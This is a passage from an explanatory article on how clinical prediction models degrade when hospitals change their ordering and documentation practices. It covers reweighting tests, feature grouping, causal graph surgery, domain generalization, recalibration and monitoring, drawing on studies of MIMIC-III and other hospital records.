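Splitting patients at random into training and test sets can hide a drop in performance that appears when a model is tested on later years. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) studied 21,877 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III. They obtained access to the year of care, which the public version of the database conceals. They predicted deaths with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Its AUROC was 0.82 when the training and test patients came from a random mix of years. When they trained it only on earlier years and tested it on later ones, its AUROC averaged 0.76, and in the worst year it was 0.29 lower than in the first test year.

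Data from a later year or a second hospital usually differ in patients and treatment as well as documentation. Artificially changing existing records avoids this problem because the patients stay the same. A developer can delete a section of a note or swap templates, as in the test proposed earlier for template revisions. Orders are harder to alter because a patient with an added order would also need an invented result.

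### An order-rate test

A developer can weight some existing patients more heavily than others so that the records resemble those of a hospital with a different testing policy, without inventing test results. The following procedure uses weights from Thams and colleagues.

1. Keep the model fixed and take held-out records from a period with stable ordering habits. Use an outcome that enters the record whether or not anyone places the order, such as death.
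2. Choose one order and list what clinicians know when they decide on it, such as the patient's age and vital signs.
3. Estimate each patient's probability of having an order, given those facts and the outcome.
4. Set new probabilities that a real policy could produce, for example by copying the ordering rate of a neighbouring hospital.
5. For each patient with an order, divide the new probability of an order by the old one. For each patient without an order, divide the new probability of no order by the old one. The result is the patient's weight.
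6. Recalculate the AUROC, the mean prediction, the frequency of the outcome and the number of alerts, counting each patient according to the weight.
7. Repeat with milder and more extreme policies, and report the point at which performance falls below a limit set in advance.

In the earlier testing example, clinicians ordered a test for 80 percent of ill patients and 10 percent of well ones, and a mandate raised these rates to 95 and 60 percent. A developer with only the old records could have estimated the effect of the mandate in advance:

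| Patients in the old records | Number | Weight | Patients they represent under the mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, with an order | 80 | 0.95 / 0.80 = 1.19 | 95 |
| Ill, no order | 20 | 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25 | 5 |
| Well, with an order | 90 | 0.60 / 0.10 = 6 | 540 |
| Well, no order | 810 | 0.40 / 0.90 = 0.44 | 360 |

On the weighted records, the old model has an AUROC of 0.675 and a mean prediction of 31 percent, the same values it would have under the mandate.

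The estimate is less precise than one from 1,000 new patients, because 90 well patients now represent 540. The weighted records give about as much precision as 285 unweighted ones, by the usual approximation. The method also assumes that the newly tested patients resemble previously tested patients with the same recorded characteristics. If clinicians never tested well patients before, weighting cannot estimate how the model would perform on them.

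Thams and colleagues simulated a hospital that tested 73 percent of ill patients and 27 percent of well ones, and a model that used both the test order and the result. A small increase in testing slightly improved the model's predictions, but a large increase made them worse. A decrease harmed the predictions more than an increase of the same size.

Developers who don't know which ordering policy to expect can search for the worst ordering pattern, as Subbaswamy and colleagues did for a sepsis model. They also ran qSOFA, a simple bedside score, on the same worst-case patients, and the sepsis model remained significantly more accurate at every level of severity they tried. This comparison is useful because a model can deteriorate and still be better than what the hospital would otherwise use.

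### Grouping entries that mean the same thing

The fall of 0.29 in Nestor's study followed the hospital's switch from CareVue to MetaVision in 2008. Heart rate was item 211 in CareVue and item 220045 in MetaVision, so a model trained on item 211 had no heart rates after the switch. *Rethinking clinical prediction* (2018), an earlier paper on the same change, found that a model trained on records from 2001 and 2002 performed worse after the switch. This is a rare case in which researchers tested a fixed model across a known change in documentation.

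Nestor and colleagues sorted 181 laboratory and vital-sign items by hand into 68 clinical groups, such as one for heart rate and one for all the ways of measuring blood sugar. They retrained each model every year on all earlier records and compared the two kinds of input:

| Model for deaths in intensive care | Average AUROC, raw items | Average AUROC, groups | Largest drop, raw items | Largest drop, groups |
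|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (neural network for sequences) | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (neural network that allows for gaps) | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Grouping improved both average performance and stability. Automatic methods did less well. Grouping items by their text descriptions helped two of the four models somewhat, and statistically compressing the raw items gave worse performance than using them unchanged.

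In *Rethinking clinical prediction*, performance stayed steady through the switch only when models used grouped inputs and were trained on all earlier years. The groups were specific to one hospital's database, so another hospital would need clinicians to define its own.

Grouping deals with differences in how measurements are named, but it doesn't remove care-process signals. Nestor's models still used whether staff had taken each measurement in a given hour and how long it had been since the last one. A rule that doubled the frequency of heart-rate checks would have changed those inputs under either system.

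### Removing the influence of an ordering policy

Thams and colleagues point out that a model that ignores everything about a test is unaffected by testing policy but may be overly cautious. In the testing example, dropping the order would leave the model with no input and an AUROC of 0.5, which is worse than the old model's 0.675 even under the mandate.

Causal-graph methods are designed to keep more of the information. The graph surgery method of Subbaswamy and colleagues starts from a diagram of causes and effects and removes the arrows pointing into the variable that may change, such as the decision to order a test. The model then predicts as if tests were ordered at random, so it can still use a test's result as evidence of illness, but not the fact that the test was ordered.

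Suppose the test is abnormal in 90 percent of ill patients and 10 percent of well ones. For a patient with an abnormal result, an ordinary model trained under the original habits predicts a risk of 89 percent, partly because someone was worried enough to order the test. The stable model uses only the 10 percent base rate and the result, and predicts 50 percent. If no test was ordered, the ordinary model predicts 2.4 percent and the stable model 10 percent.

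| | Original habits | Mandate | Everyone tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, ordinary model | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| AUROC, stable model | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Mean prediction, ordinary model | 10% | 18% | 23% |
| Mean prediction, stable model | 12% | 11% | 10% |
| Patients who are ill | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The stable model is less accurate than the ordinary model before the mandate. Its main advantage is that its predicted probabilities stay close to the true rates afterward, even while nobody is checking. In this example it never ranks patients better than the ordinary model, although it could if a new policy reversed the link between orders and illness. A hospital that would notice the mandate within a week and update the ordinary model has less reason to accept the lower accuracy.

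Developers need the diagram to use such a method, and *I-SPEC* describes how to learn one from data. A program pools records from several hospitals, adds the hospital as a variable that no other variable can cause, and uses statistical tests to find which variables are linked. The variables directly linked to the hospital may shift between hospitals, and the developer chooses which of these shifts to guard against. The program then looks for the most accurate prediction rule that stays the same under those shifts. Searching every subset of inputs quickly becomes impractical, since 20 inputs have more than a million subsets. The rule protects only against the shifts the developer chose, and only if the learned diagram is right.

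The sepsis experiment suggests roughly how large a shift must be before this effort is worthwhile. Subbaswamy and colleagues compared an ordinary random forest with one trained by graph surgery, evaluating each on the patients and ordering patterns on which it did worst. The graph surgery model was significantly more accurate only when they limited the evaluation to the worst 10 percent of patients or fewer. The second hospital, which ordered the test twice as often, corresponded to the worst 39 percent, so graph surgery had no clear advantage for a change of that size.

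### Training across hospitals or periods

Other methods, known as domain generalization, need no diagram. They use records from several hospitals or periods and favour patterns that hold in all of them, which researchers hope will also hold elsewhere. Researchers compare these methods with ordinary training, which pools all the records and minimizes the average error.

*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022) tested several such methods on intensive-care records from one Boston hospital. The inputs included many care-process signals, such as the presence of laboratory tests, prescriptions and procedures. An ordinary model trained on data from 2008 to 2010 had an AUROC for sepsis up to 0.090 lower on data from 2017 to 2019. That drop meant about one more missed case among 100 patients, 11 of whom would develop sepsis.

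Guo and colleagues then trained models on records from 2008 to 2016 and tested them on records from 2017 to 2019. Methods designed for robustness did no better overall than ordinary training on the same years. Differences in AUROC ranged from −0.003 to 0.050, some favouring the robustness methods and others favouring ordinary training. Some of the robustness methods also used unlabelled records from the test period, which didn't help.

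A likely reason is that the methods can only learn what stayed constant in the past. *I-SPEC* gives an example with X-rays. If the training hospitals differ in their equipment but all follow the same imaging protocol, a method may learn to ignore the equipment and still fail at a hospital with a different protocol. Similarly, a model trained on records from 2008 to 2016 can't learn to ignore a template that a hospital adopts in 2017.

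Comparisons between hospitals are somewhat more favourable. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that special methods were marginally better than pooled training in some realistic scenarios, but only when the misleading correlation that the researchers introduced was strong. *Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization* (2025) reports larger gains for predicting readmission at new hospitals. The base model had an AUROC of 0.513, the robust methods scored between 0.540 and 0.621, and an "oracle" reached 0.693. If the oracle learned from the new hospitals' own records, as the name suggests, the best method closed about 60 percent of the gap. However, the base model was easy to beat because it was barely better than chance, and an AUROC of 0.621 is modest for a model that a hospital would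 rely on.

Training on far more patients may also help. In *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to predict the next day's medical codes in Stanford patients' records, then used the networks' summaries of each patient as inputs to simple models for outcomes such as death and readmission. On the tasks where performance declined, these models' AUROC fell by an average of 3 percent after five to nine years, compared with 7 percent for a model that used simple indicators of past codes and tests.

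These networks learn from diagnoses, drugs, procedures and laboratory codes, so their greater stability doesn't come from avoiding care-process signals. Part of it may come from the software adding each code's broader categories, so that a code for impacted earwax also counts as an ear disorder. If coders switch to a neighbouring code, the broader category stays the same. The experiment didn't test this explanation separately.

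### Missing-value indicators

Some developers model care-process signals openly instead of suppressing them. The simplest way is to add missing-value indicators, which record whether staff took a measurement. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* reports that indicators improve predictions more when the pattern of missing values carries more information. It also warns that developers must keep monitoring and revising such models, because the reasons for taking a measurement can change quickly.

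Sisk and colleagues see little cause for concern if a hospital uses the model where it was developed, but caution that the model may not transfer to places with different measurement protocols. A new protocol at the same hospital would cause the same problem.

Groenwold's simulation, described earlier, is the clearest demonstration of this risk, but it probably makes the alternative, multiple imputation, look safer than it would be in a hospital. The simulation filled in missing values using the outcome, which a hospital doesn't know when it needs the prediction. This would explain why multiple imputation scored 0.663 with half the values missing, the same as with every patient measured. Using only the measured values to fill the gaps would give about 0.58, which would still beat the indicator's 0.541, but by about 0.04 instead of 0.12.

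More elaborate models, such as the one Jeanselme and colleagues tested on weekend admissions, learn the timing of measurements together with the outcome. Nobody appears to have tested such a model across a change as large as a new testing mandate.

### The proposal to build on physiology

*Physiology as a Lingua Franca for Clinical Machine Learning* (Sarma, Reinertsen and colleagues, 2020) proposes that clinical models should by default predict physiological variables, "even at the expense of prediction accuracy". Its example is a neural network that predicts both acute kidney injury and the patient's future laboratory values, including creatinine and sodium. If the network predicts an injury but normal laboratory values, clinicians can give the warning less weight, and developers can examine what went wrong.

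The article is a commentary and reports no experiment. Its proposal concerns a model's target more than its inputs, so a network could still predict a high creatinine largely from a physician having ordered the test three times since midnight. A physiological target avoids labels based on billing codes, but creatinine results exist only for patients whose clinicians order the test. Researchers would need to run the order-rate test on such a model to find out whether the proposal reduces dependence on care processes.

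### Recalibration and retraining

If a hospital keeps its care-process signals, it has to update the model when they change. Recalibration leaves the model as it is and converts its old predictions into new ones. In the testing example, the old model predicts 47 percent for patients with an order and 2.4 percent for the others, while the mandate has reduced the true risks to 15 and 1.4 percent. A common method fits two numbers to recent records:

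new log-odds = −1.65 + 0.71 × old log-odds.

This restores the correct risks for patients with and without an order. A simpler method subtracts the same amount from every patient's log-odds until the average prediction is right. Here, that method predicts a risk of about 15 percent for patients with an order but only 0.5 percent for those without one, about a third of their true risk.

Neither method recovers the lost AUROC, which stays at 0.675 because the ranking of patients doesn't change. Recalibration would also stop the hospital's alerts if the threshold stayed at 20 percent. The old model produced 635 alerts at that threshold under the mandate, but the recalibrated model's highest prediction is 15 percent.

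Recalibration therefore suits models whose predicted risks have become less accurate but that still rank patients as well as before, such as the kidney-injury models at the US veterans' hospitals. To improve the ranking, developers have to retrain the model, preferably with more useful inputs such as the results of the additional tests.

Training on recent records can work better than training on a larger number of old ones. In the Boston records from 2008 to 2019, Guo and colleagues found that ordinary training on data through 2016 instead of 2010 raised the AUROC for 2017 to 2019 by up to 0.049. Training on data from 2017 to 2019 raised it by up to another 0.071, with fewer than half as many training patients. Hospitals can't train on future records, so this second gain is an upper limit on what faster updates could achieve.

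Retraining can also be slow to work after an abrupt change. With raw items, most of Nestor and colleagues' models did not recover quickly after the software switch, despite yearly retraining on all earlier records. Only GRU-D began to recover, after about two years of new data. Most of the training records still used the old item numbers, which no longer appeared for new patients.

### Monitoring documentation

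Hospitals can update a model sooner if they monitor the medical record as well as the model's accuracy. An order rate alone is hard to interpret because it can rise when ordering practice changes or when more patients are ill. The share of abnormal results helps to distinguish these causes. The table uses the same hypothetical test as before, with 20 percent of patients ill in the outbreak instead of 10 percent.

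| | Patients with an order | Results that are abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Original habits | 17% | 48% |
| Testing mandate | 64% | 22% |
| Testing halved | 8.5% | 48% |
| Outbreak, same ordering habits | 24% | 63% |

The mandate raises the order rate and lowers the share of abnormal results, while the outbreak raises both. Real changes will often combine these effects, so this comparison can justify an investigation but can't establish the cause.

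Researchers have tested little of this kind of monitoring as a warning of model failure:

| What to monitor | What could prompt a check | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Missing and delayed inputs | A form stops supplying a value | Tested in Kopanitsa's four deployed systems, where it gave earlier warning than outcomes |
| Order rates and abnormal results | More orders, fewer of them abnormal | Proposed; the SEP-1 studies measured order rates but ran no model |
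| Diagnosis codes against treatments | Anaemia codes triple while transfusions rise by half | Wennberg and colleagues used it to study coding, not model errors |
| Note length | A sudden change in one department | Proposed |
| Template version | A new version on some wards | Proposed; the Epic logs behind TRACE record template use |
| Scribe use, by vendor and version | Every draft changes on the same day | Proposed; Irvine's audit trail kept the drafts |

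Note length would be a poor monitor by itself, since it would have missed the shift in visit levels in early 2021.

Monitoring can also be combined with the order-rate test. Outcomes such as readmission take weeks to observe, but a change in the ordering rate is visible within days. Before any outcomes are known, a developer can enter the new rate in step 4 of the test and estimate how far off the model's predictions are likely to be. If the estimated error is large enough, the hospital can raise the alert threshold or switch off the alerts until it has enough new records to recalibrate the model.
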